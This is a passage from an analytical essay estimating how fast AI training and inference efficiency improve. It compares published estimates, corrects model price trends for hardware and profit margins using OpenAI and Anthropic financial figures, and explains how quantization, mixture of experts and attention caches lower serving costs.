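This result agrees well with the baseline, and it covers post-training, the stage in which developers fine-tune a model after it has learned to predict text. But γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the relationship levels off somewhat for the largest models. If γ is lower at the scale of the best models, efficiency has improved faster than 3.5-fold a year. The time horizon also rises when a model reasons for longer before it answers. The calculation counts that rise as a training gain, even though longer reasoning makes each task more expensive to run.

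### Savings that grow with scale

All three estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with older and newer designs.

They first took a small modern transformer, the type of network that almost all current language models use, and replaced its components with older versions one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Compared with an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017, all the changes together reduced compute 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better datasets,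 better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts (a design in which each token uses only part of the model) brought the total to about 76-fold, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. In both designs, the loss above its theoretical minimum fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. A transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067 / 0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The saving, measured as the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute, grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the saving was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

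Extrapolating these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a notable model's training budget in 2023, gives a much larger total:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The second row comes from correcting an influential 2020 scaling rule, which had led developers to make models too large for their training data. The benefit of this correction also grows with scale for very large runs.

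A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. That is a halving time of about 11 months, which is inside the baseline's 95% interval. The experiments are therefore consistent with the baseline for large models, but they change the explanation for it. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with about 20% of the progress (in log terms). In the reconstruction by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72%. Much of the progress that looked like a steady series of discoveries may have come from one invention that became more valuable as developers used more compute.

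Anyone who states a single yearly factor therefore has to specify the scale and the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with a larger training budget than the last. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A developer who used only 10¹⁶ FLOP per run might have gained about 20-fold from better methods over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law (a doubling of chip performance every two years) gives in a decade.

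The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale that matters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, shifts the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning.

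A University of Chicago team also reviewed earlier innovations and ran some small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important innovations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale dependence as weak evidence against projecting past rates forward. The evidence does seem weak, because the next important method may not depend on scale in the same way. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, which scale dependence cannot explain.

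### Better data, post-training and tools

Data quality is the most likely source of gains that the experiments missed. The baseline already includes these gains but doesn't separate them from others. If a model reaches the same loss with half as many tokens, the cause may be a better learning algorithm or cleaner text, and the formula gives the same result either way.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of the measured progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture of sources and write synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI finds this plausible because the other explanations seem too small to account for the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would imply a million-fold difference in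 efficiency between them, which is more than the differences in their designs can explain.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments comparing older and newer model designs and training data. For models, they compared the design of GPT-2 with that of OLMo 2, which has a newer optimizer, activation functions and other components. For data, they compared OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, with collections such as UltraFineWeb, a scrape of the whole web filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. They concluded that most of the progress came from data, but called it naive to infer that the work on models mattered much less.

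The size of the data effect is uncertain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Gains from data multiply with gains from better designs, so a threefold gain would close about half of the remaining gap to 22,000-fold in log terms. Data may also have become less important recently. Millidge sees signs that algorithms now contribute more than they did in 2022 to 2024, through advances such as reinforcement learning, the new Muon optimizer and DeepSeek's changes to the transformer.

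The baseline excludes post-training. By one estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite, the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That is a large gain within about a year, but it required longer and more expensive answers. Researchers cannot yet turn such gains into a reliable yearly rate because developers publish too little about their post-training compute.

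Counting FLOP also misses tools that save time or money without saving operations. FlashAttention organises part of a transformer's computation so that the chip spends less time moving data. This makes training faster and uses less energy, but the number of FLOP stays the same. Other techniques make large training runs less likely to fail, which also doesn't show up in the count. Software that lets a model search the web or run programs can raise its score without more training. Most of these improvements do show up in prices.

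Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that training compute needs fall tenfold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The essay draws partly on direct comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU after about the same amount of training compute, which implies a yearly gain of two- to fivefold. The best guess is well above that range, and the essay's author says the guess might change from day to day.

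### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best methods achieve in the largest training runs. One measure of frontier progress is how much more compute a developer would need to match this year's best model using last year's methods.

If a better method saved the same fraction of compute at every scale, frontier developers and followers would progress at the same rate. The baseline assumes this, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two rates. If the savings grew with scale, frontier progress would be faster, since the largest runs would gain the most. However, followers have an advantage because they can train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation) and prepare for benchmarks that the leaders have already made popular.

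The available estimates suggest that catch-up has recently been faster. Using the same data for both groups, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that compute needs fell about sixfold a year for models that set capability records and about ninefold a year for models that set efficiency records at any capability level. The ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely. The researchers also excluded models they knew to be distilled, which may have hidden some of the followers' advantage.

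*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages several benchmarks. It then applied nearly the same procedure as Epoch AI's price study to models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute instead of price. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in training compute per year. An average that gave more weight to the scores MIRI considered most informative was about 60-fold per year.

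Like the short price series, each of these lines is weak because it depends on a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that the method occasionally produces absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. One objection in the discussion of the full version of MIRI's post was that later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks and to use reasoning, which trades training compute for inference compute. MIRI forecasts a lower rate for the following year, about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

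| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly factor | Range | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, at 2023 scale | loss | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | loss | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 0.99 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizon | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 | 1.27 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability records | place on a capability scale | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.77 |
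| Ho, Denain and colleagues, efficiency records | place on a capability scale | 9 | 3 to 40 | 2.20 |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | capability in general | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.30 |
| MIRI, median | score on a benchmark index | 16 | not given | 2.77 |
| MIRI, weighted average | score on a benchmark index | 60 | not given | 4.05 |

The ranges are not equivalent. For example, the range in the first row reflects only the 25% change in the gap between the two powers.

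Studies that follow the cheapest model to reach an old score measure catch-up. Epoch AI's price study did this over nearly the same years as MIRI's study, and both include post-training gains, so MIRI's figures are a closer match for it than the 2024 baseline is. In log terms, Epoch AI's median price trend is only 1.4 times as fast as MIRI's median and slightly slower than MIRI's weighted average. *The Price of Progress* reports price declines of five- to tenfold a year, which are slower than either of MIRI's figures. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from comparing recent catch-up in price with an older average for pre-training.

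The same distinction weakens the agreement between the baseline and the adjusted price trend in *The Price of Progress*, which are both close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence, because one figure concerns training and the other inference, where most of the gain comes from distillation. If catch-up in training runs at 16-fold a year or more, then training efficiency has improved faster than runtime efficiency, as the square-root rule for parameters would also predict. Under that rule, a 16-fold fall in training compute would go with a fourfold fall in compute per token, and a 60-fold fall with a roughly eightfold one.

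MIRI's figures are too uncertain to establish this reversal. Models tuned to the benchmarks could also distort both these figures and the price trends in the same way, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if they came from unrelated data.

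## Removing hardware and profit margins from the price trend

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of better chips and lower profit margins from the price trend. They attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to technical progress. That rate is close to the 2.7-fold baseline for training compute. Their hardware correction is reasonably sound. Their margin correction is much weaker, and the available financial figures for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that margins have been growing.

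### Splitting the fall into three factors

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model. A host that charges far more than its costs risks losing customers to a cheaper host of the same model. Gundlach and colleagues therefore assume that the lowest price of an open-weight model stays near the cost of serving it. The developer of a closed model has no rival selling the same product, so it can charge more.

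They repeated their regression of cost on score and date using only open-weight models on the price-performance frontier. The cost of a fixed score fell 4.60-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.68-fold on AIME. There were too few open-weight results on SWE-bench Verified for an estimate. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware:

technical factor = open-weight factor / hardware factor

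If the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43 in the annual price decline. Removing it leaves a technical factor of 3.22 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) and 3.28 on AIME (1.36 to 7.89).

The paper estimates the effect of margins by dividing the trend for closed models by the trend for open-weight ones. Its tables give a rate for all models but not for closed models alone, so the closest calculation from the published numbers is to divide the all-model rate by the open-weight rate. This probably understates the difference between the closed and open-weight trends, since the all-model sample includes open-weight models.

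| Cause | GPQA Diamond: factor | Log rate | Share | AIME: factor | Log rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | 3.22 | 1.17 | 70% | 3.28 | 1.19 | 48% |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 0.36 | 21% | 1.43 | 0.36 | 15% |
| Shrinking margins | 1.15 | 0.14 | 9% | 2.49 | 0.91 | 37% |
| All three | 5.3 | 1.67 | 100% | 11.7 | 2.46 | 100% |

The shares are fractions of the total log rate.

The technical factor is almost the same on both benchmarks, so nearly all the difference between them appears in the margin row. This is suspicious because a provider charges the same price per token for chemistry questions as for competition mathematics, so the markup on a given model cannot depend on the benchmark. The frontier contains somewhat different models on each benchmark, which could explain part of the difference. But closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics than open-weight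 models did, and the calculation would count that extra improvement as a fall in margins.

The margin factor is also very imprecise. If the two regressions were independent, its 90% interval would run from about 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.8 to 8.2 on AIME. The regressions share models, so the true intervals are probably narrower. On GPQA Diamond, at least, the data are compatible with no change in margins.

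### Whether open-weight prices follow costs

For the method to work, open-weight hosts' ratio of price to cost must stay constant over the period, but they don't need to price exactly at cost. As an invented example, suppose hosts charged 1.5 times their cost in April 2024, when the price data begin, and exactly their cost in November 2025, when the data end. This change would account for a 1.29-fold fall in price each year and reduce the technical factor on GPQA Diamond from 3.22 to about 2.5. If hosts instead ended the period selling at 20% below cost, the technical factor would be about 2.2.

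Costs can also fall because a host gets more customers. A chip can process many requests together in a batch, but a host with little traffic cannot fill its batches. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud chips delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy with batches of 64 requests as with single requests. A host whose traffic grew during 2024 and 2025 could have cut its prices without any new technique. Automated researchers that already keep a company's chips busy would gain nothing from fuller batches, so this saving should not count towards future progress.

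Hosts also differ in speed, and faster service usually costs more per token. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest host of each model to limit this problem. In an online discussion of an earlier version, they agreed that many hosts' prices may still reflect a preference for speed.

That earlier version, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong, instead removes hardware by comparing older and newer models at their current prices, collected mostly in May 2025. All the hosts could use the chips available then, so better chips cannot explain why newer models cost less. A regression on open-weight models gave a yearly price fall of three- to fourfold at a fixed score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Following the cheapest open-weight model in each band of scores gave a yearly fall of 7- to 28-fold, with a geometric mean of about 12.

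The regression result supports the later estimate, while the banded result suggests it may be too low. However, comparing current prices can exaggerate progress because the cheaper hosts may have stopped offering old models. Prices per token also don't reflect any growth in the number of tokens used per task. The price of input tokens fell almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens, so the price of running a model that writes long answers would have fallen more slowly than the blended price.

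Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by a few months to a year. A constant lag would not affect the estimated rate, but a shrinking lag would make open-weight prices fall faster than the underlying technology improved, and a growing lag would make them fall more slowly. The comparison is probably most reliable at low and moderate costs, where open-weight models made up much of the GPQA Diamond frontier in November 2025. Closed models made up most of the top of the frontier, where prices have fallen fastest.

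The threefold estimate also depends heavily on the restriction to frontier models. When all open-weight models are included, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond is 0.85 (90% interval 0.43 to 1.70), which would mean that a fixed score became slightly more expensive. On AIME it is 1.86. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference in their earlier work and wrote that they did not quite know why it arose in a competitive market. The threefold rate is therefore best read as progress among the cheapest models for their score, which was faster than progress for a typical open-weight model.

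### Choosing the hardware rate

The 30% figure comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). It is a rise in performance per dollar, but Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a fall in cost, so they removed slightly too much of the price decline. Dividing by 1.30 instead gives technical factors of 3.54 on GPQA Diamond and 3.60 on AIME.

Rahman's estimate tracks leading chips at their inflation-adjusted release prices and includes the cost of the surrounding server. A more recent Epoch AI estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it each quarter. On this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Most of the period Gundlach and colleagues studied falls within the faster phase.

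| Hardware rate used | Yearly factor | Technical factor, GPQA Diamond | Technical factor, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, 30% more performance per dollar | 1.30 | 3.54 | 3.60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 30% lower cost | 1.43 | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Epoch AI, chips bought in 2025 against 2024 | 1.91 | 2.41 | 2.45 |

The last row probably removes too much, because hosts in 2025 were still using many chips they had bought earlier. It still leaves a technical factor of about 2.4. The choice among these rates matters much less than the uncertainty in the price trend.

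Epoch AI uses the purchase prices of chips, and it values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. A host that rents its chips also pays the cloud company's margin, and rental prices may follow a different trend from purchase prices. Chip prices also leave out the costs of electricity and buildings, which may not fall at the same rate.

When chips are scarce, their owners can keep rents high even as new chips offer more performance per dollar. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When the company runs short, it buys extra capacity at short notice, which typically costs more per unit. If hosts' rents fell more slowly than purchase prices during 2024 and 2025, the table's hardware adjustment is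 too large and the technical factor should be higher.

The error could also run in the other direction, because these rates use peak speeds from specification sheets. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and for small batches this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A new chip with much faster memory can therefore serve more tokens per dollar than expected from its peak speed. In that case the hardware factor is too small, and some of the apparent software progress came from better chips.

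Epoch AI also adjusts for numerical precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by using numbers half as long therefore counts as no faster. Any saving that hosts make by running models at lower precision stays in the technical factor, even when it depends on chips designed for lower precision.

### The energy-based estimate

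Gundlach and colleagues cite independent support for their threefold rate from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1-fold improvement after controlling for hardware. But the two figures measure different things.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. For each year they paired the best such model with a leading chip, then divided its success rate on a large set of questions by the power the chip drew. Success per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. They attribute a 3.1-fold gain to better models and a 1.7-fold gain to better chips.

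The 3.1-fold increase took place over two years, or about 1.8-fold a year. It is the ratio between success rates, which rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, so it does not hold capability fixed. Someone who wanted a 71.3% success rate in 2023 would have needed a much more capable model, and the ratio does not show what running it would have cost. The result is compatible with a threefold yearly fall in cost, but also with much faster or slower rates.

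The study is more informative about hardware. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured energy per answer instead of power, the chips' contribution rose from 1.7-fold to 5.9-fold over two years, or about 2.4-fold a year, because the newer chips also finished sooner. Dividing the open-weight price trend on GPQA Diamond by 2.4 would leave a technical factor of only 1.9.

This is probably an extreme case. The chip used for 2023 was Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000, whose data sheet dates from 2019, so the comparison covers more than two years of chip design. The main tests also ran one question at a time, which makes memory speed matter more than it does for a busy host, and energy savings are not the same as dollar savings. Still, the case shows that peak speed can leave out a large part of the gain from better hardware.

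### Competition and the unexplained remainder

Du breaks down the fall in token costs differently, attributing −0.9% of it to chips and 103.7% to a residual. Du calls this residual total factor productivity, an economist's term for output growth that the measured inputs do not explain, and concludes that software and model design drove the decline. But the residual includes everything the breakdown leaves out, so it would also include any fall in profit margins.

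Other parts of Du's study suggest that competition mattered. A standard index of market concentration, on which 10,000 is a monopoly, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. A statistical test also places a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a much lower price than GPT-4 and DeepSeek began selling a model at $0.14 per million tokens. Du interprets the break as a switch from technology-driven to competition-driven price cuts. If that is right, part of the residual reflects competition rather than productivity.

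Both readings are uncertain. The test uses only 60 price records and does not hold quality fixed, so a cluster of cheap models released at about the same time could produce the break. DeepSeek may also have been able to charge so little because its model needed much less compute per token. In that case, competition forced other companies to cut prices, but technical progress made DeepSeek's low price possible.

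### Reported margins at OpenAI and Anthropic

If shrinking margins explain much of the fall in closed-model prices, they should be visible in the developers' accounts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the cost of serving customers. A company with a gross margin of m charges 1 / (1 − m) times its serving cost, so a company with a 50% margin charges twice its cost.

| Company and period | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of serving cost | Where the figure comes from |
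|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | −94% | 0.5 | report by The Information |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 12% | 1.1 | calculated from the company's filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | 6.8 | calculated from the company's filing |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2025 | 33% | 1.5 | shareholder documents seen by The Information |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | 39% | 1.6 | shareholder documents seen by The Information |

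On these figures, both companies' margins rose. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its serving costs rose only about 2.3-fold.

The evidence behind the figures varies in quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* repeats the 2024 margin from The Information without a named source, and also reports that Anthropic expected a 50% margin for 2025. The OpenAI margins come from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's half-year figures come from the company itself, and companies usually publish half-year accounts in such filings without a full audit.

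Audited figures exist, but they do not isolate the profit margin on serving customers. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for the whole company, based on audited documents that Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives a 2025 total of $7.33 billion for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, but this includes training and research.

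The two companies' margins are not directly comparable either. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic records its payments to those partners under sales and marketing, not as serving costs. Tom's Hardware calculates that even after subtracting partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

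A company's average margin can rise even if its margin on a fixed capability does not. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes Anthropic as saying that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could earn a high margin on its newest models while selling older capabilities close to cost. Scarce computing capacity may also have raised the average, since a company that cannot serve everyone can concentrate on customers who pay more.

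Developers also have to recover the cost of building their models, whereas open-weight hosts don't have to pay for research on the models they serve. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 would be about 55.5% if half of its research and development counted as a cost of revenue. Without another source of money, a closed developer cannot keep its prices close to serving cost indefinitely, which limits how far competition can push them down.

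List prices are little help in separating cost from margin. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where the price of an existing closed model changed. If serving costs fall while the price stays the same, the margin grows until the developer releases a replacement. The replacement's price reflects both its own cost and a new decision about profit.

Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributed both savings to lower prices and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. If that is accurate, falling costs funded these price cuts, but outsiders cannot verify this.

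The accounts therefore give little reason to think that closed-model prices fell faster because margins shrank. After correcting only for hardware, prices across all frontier models on AIME fell 8.2-fold a year. If closed developers improved their efficiency faster than open-weight ones, 8.2-fold is a better estimate of technical progress than 3.3-fold. If closed developers' margins on these models also rose, even 8.2-fold is too low.

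### How much of the gap closes

The table below follows the log rate through each correction, using the hardware factor of 1.43.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price trend, all frontier models | 1.67 | 2.46 |
| After removing hardware | 1.31 | 2.10 |
| After also removing margins | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Training baseline | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the two corrections close about three-quarters of the gap on GPQA Diamond and almost seven-eighths on AIME. The hardware correction alone closes about half the gap on GPQA Diamond but only a quarter on AIME, so the AIME result depends mostly on the doubtful correction for margins.

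The remaining difference is well within the error. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for technical progress runs from a log rate of 0.43 to 1.91, so runtime efficiency could be improving at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the baseline training rate.

The same corrections would not close the gap for the fastest published price trends. Dividing Epoch AI's median of 50-fold a year by 1.43 for hardware and by 2.49, the larger of the two margin factors, leaves about 14-fold. This calculation is rough because it applies corrections from one set of models to another, but more than half of the gap to the training baseline remains in log terms. The corrected rate is much closer to MIRI's median of 16-fold for training compute. For Epoch AI's price trends, the choice of training estimate therefore matters more than the corrections for hardware and margins.

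## Estimating what quantization, sparsity and serving software contribute

With the effects of cheaper chips and thinner margins removed, the open-weight price trend implies that costs fall about threefold a year. Part of that fall comes from smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and part from techniques that make a given model cheaper to run. Most of the savings from these techniques don't show up in a FLOP count, and most of the techniques can reduce costs only so far. The savings are large enough to explain the modest gap between the threefold rate and the training baseline, but not Epoch AI's median price trend of 50-fold a year.

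### What a generated token costs

To generate a token, a chip must do about 2 FLOP of arithmetic per parameter and also spend time reading the parameters from memory. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip must read all the parameters again for every token of an answer. With batching, a chip answering 50 requests at once uses each read of the parameters for all 50.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out the chip time per token. The simplest case is a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) running on one chip with short texts. When memory speed is the limit,

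chip time per token = p × N / (b × B)

and when arithmetic is the limit,

chip time per token = 2 × N / C

N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can read per second, and C the FLOP it can do per second. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the larger of the two results applies. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour, 0.1 milliseconds of chip time per token costs about 6 cents per million tokens.

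Only the first formula contains b, so adding requests lowers the cost until the two results are equal:

b* = p × C / (2 × B)

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and read 3.3 trillion bytes per second, which gives a b* of about 300. Serving one request at a time, it would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Batching more than about 300 requests makes users wait longer without lowering the cost.

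The chip also has to read each request's stored context. A transformer's attention mechanism computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has seen. The chip keeps them in a cache (the KV cache) so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each request has its own text, so batching cannot spread the cost of reading its cache. If the cache takes up K bytes per request, the memory-limited cost becomes

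chip time per token = p × N / (b × B) + K / B

In a large batch, the first term nearly disappears, leaving the second. K grows in proportion to text length, so the cache accounts for most of the cost of long conversations.

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, unlike those of an answer, so it can read the parameters once for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic usually limits the speed. Engineers call reading the prompt "prefill" and writing the answer "decode".

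A larger batch lowers the cost per token but slows the service for each user. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, measured this trade-off with the research firm SemiAnalysis's open benchmark. Serving DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second for each user, and around $4 at 125 tokens per second. Speed alone therefore changed the cost about sevenfold. Anthropic sold a version of Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the same trade-off. If a price series does not hold speed fixed, a price drop that comes from slower service can therefore look like technical progress.

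### Quantization

Developers have usually stored parameters as 16-bit numbers, which quantization rounds to 8 or 4 bits. Each halving of the bits halves the time the chip needs to read the parameters and frees memory for more requests. It also doubles the speed of arithmetic on chips with circuits for the shorter format, such as the H100, which can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Developers can also round the numbers that pass between layers, which makes the cache smaller and reduces traffic between chips.

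At a fixed batch size, halving the number of bits can at most double a chip's output, and the measured gain is smaller. Patel and colleagues compared Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, with well-tuned H100s running at 8 bits. The rack produced up to 65 times as many tokens per chip at 8 bits and up to 100 times as many at 4 bits. This suggests that going from 8 bits to 4 raised output about 1.5-fold, though the two peaks may come from different speeds per user. Halving the bits raises the top speed even less, by 26% in Erdil's approximation for large models spread over many chips. The shortest time per token falls only with the cube root of the number of bits, because the chips also have to wait for each other.

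Rounding discards information, but it is hard to tell how much quality a model loses. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They don't find this very reassuring, because GSM8K is too easy to reveal much and developers often tune quantized models on such popular tests, so users may notice a loss that the benchmark missed. Some of the fall in price at a fixed score may therefore reflect lower quality.

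The number of bits per parameter can be halved only a few more times. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on several chips in 2026. Every configuration it lists already uses 4 bits, so two more halvings would reach a single bit per parameter.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token. The model does about 18 times less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size. The saving over a dense model of equal quality must be smaller, because that model would need fewer than 671 billion parameters.

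Sparsity saves less reading than arithmetic. Different requests use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts at random, the share that a batch of b tokens needs is

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For DeepSeek R1, s is 32. The formula gives 12% for a batch of 4 and 64% for a batch of 32. Patel and colleagues measured about 50% to 60% for a batch of 32, slightly below the formula's result, as expected if the router favours some experts. In a batch of several hundred, the chips read nearly the whole model at every step.

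Erdil's cost estimates suggest that sparsity can reduce the cost of serving a model much less than it reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, uses 11 times fewer parameters per token than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Yet Erdil estimates that it costs $1.10 per million tokens to serve, against $1.31 for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 is also almost twice as fast in this comparison, so the cost difference at equal speed would be larger, but probably still far less than 11-fold.

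Providers recover more of the saving by spreading the experts over many chips. On a single 8-chip server, each chip holds 32 of DeepSeek R1's experts per layer. On 64 chips, each holds 4. This leaves more memory for caches, and each expert receives tokens from eight times as many chips, so each read of its parameters serves more tokens. The chips then have to exchange tokens constantly, which requires a fast network. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a chip in a 72-chip GB200 rack produces almost three times as many tokens as a B200, although the two have the same computing die. At 130 tokens per second, the batches are small and the advantage nearly disappears. An analyst who corrects only for the price of peak arithmetic would attribute this gain to software, although much of it comes from faster connections between chips.

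Prices give only indirect evidence about sparsity. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models by cost and score on GPQA Diamond. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier at moderate and high cost, while dense models were the better value at the lowest scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert needs some minimum size to be useful, and that routing and communication overheads matter more for small models. But the sparse models were often newer and had better data and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

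### Smaller attention caches

In the original transformer, attention has many parallel parts called heads, and each head stores its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. Latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores a single compressed vector for each token and computes attention from it.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 64 attention heads, and each key and value has 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 64 × 128, or 16,384, numbers per token in every layer. If each group of eight heads shared keys and values, the model would store 2,048. With latent vectors of 512 numbers, the length DeepSeek-V3 uses, it would store 1/32 as many numbers as with ordinary attention.

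Latent attention needs more arithmetic in exchange for a smaller cache, about four times as much for the attention step in DeepSeek-V3. This is usually a good trade because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity when memory is the limit. Erdil notes that these models are unusual because arithmetic tends to become their limit in long texts. Reducing the cache further would then save little. Developers also have to choose the attention design before training, so a company that only hosts a finished model cannot easily add it. A host can compress the cache after training, but Erdil leaves this out of the cost model because it degrades the output.

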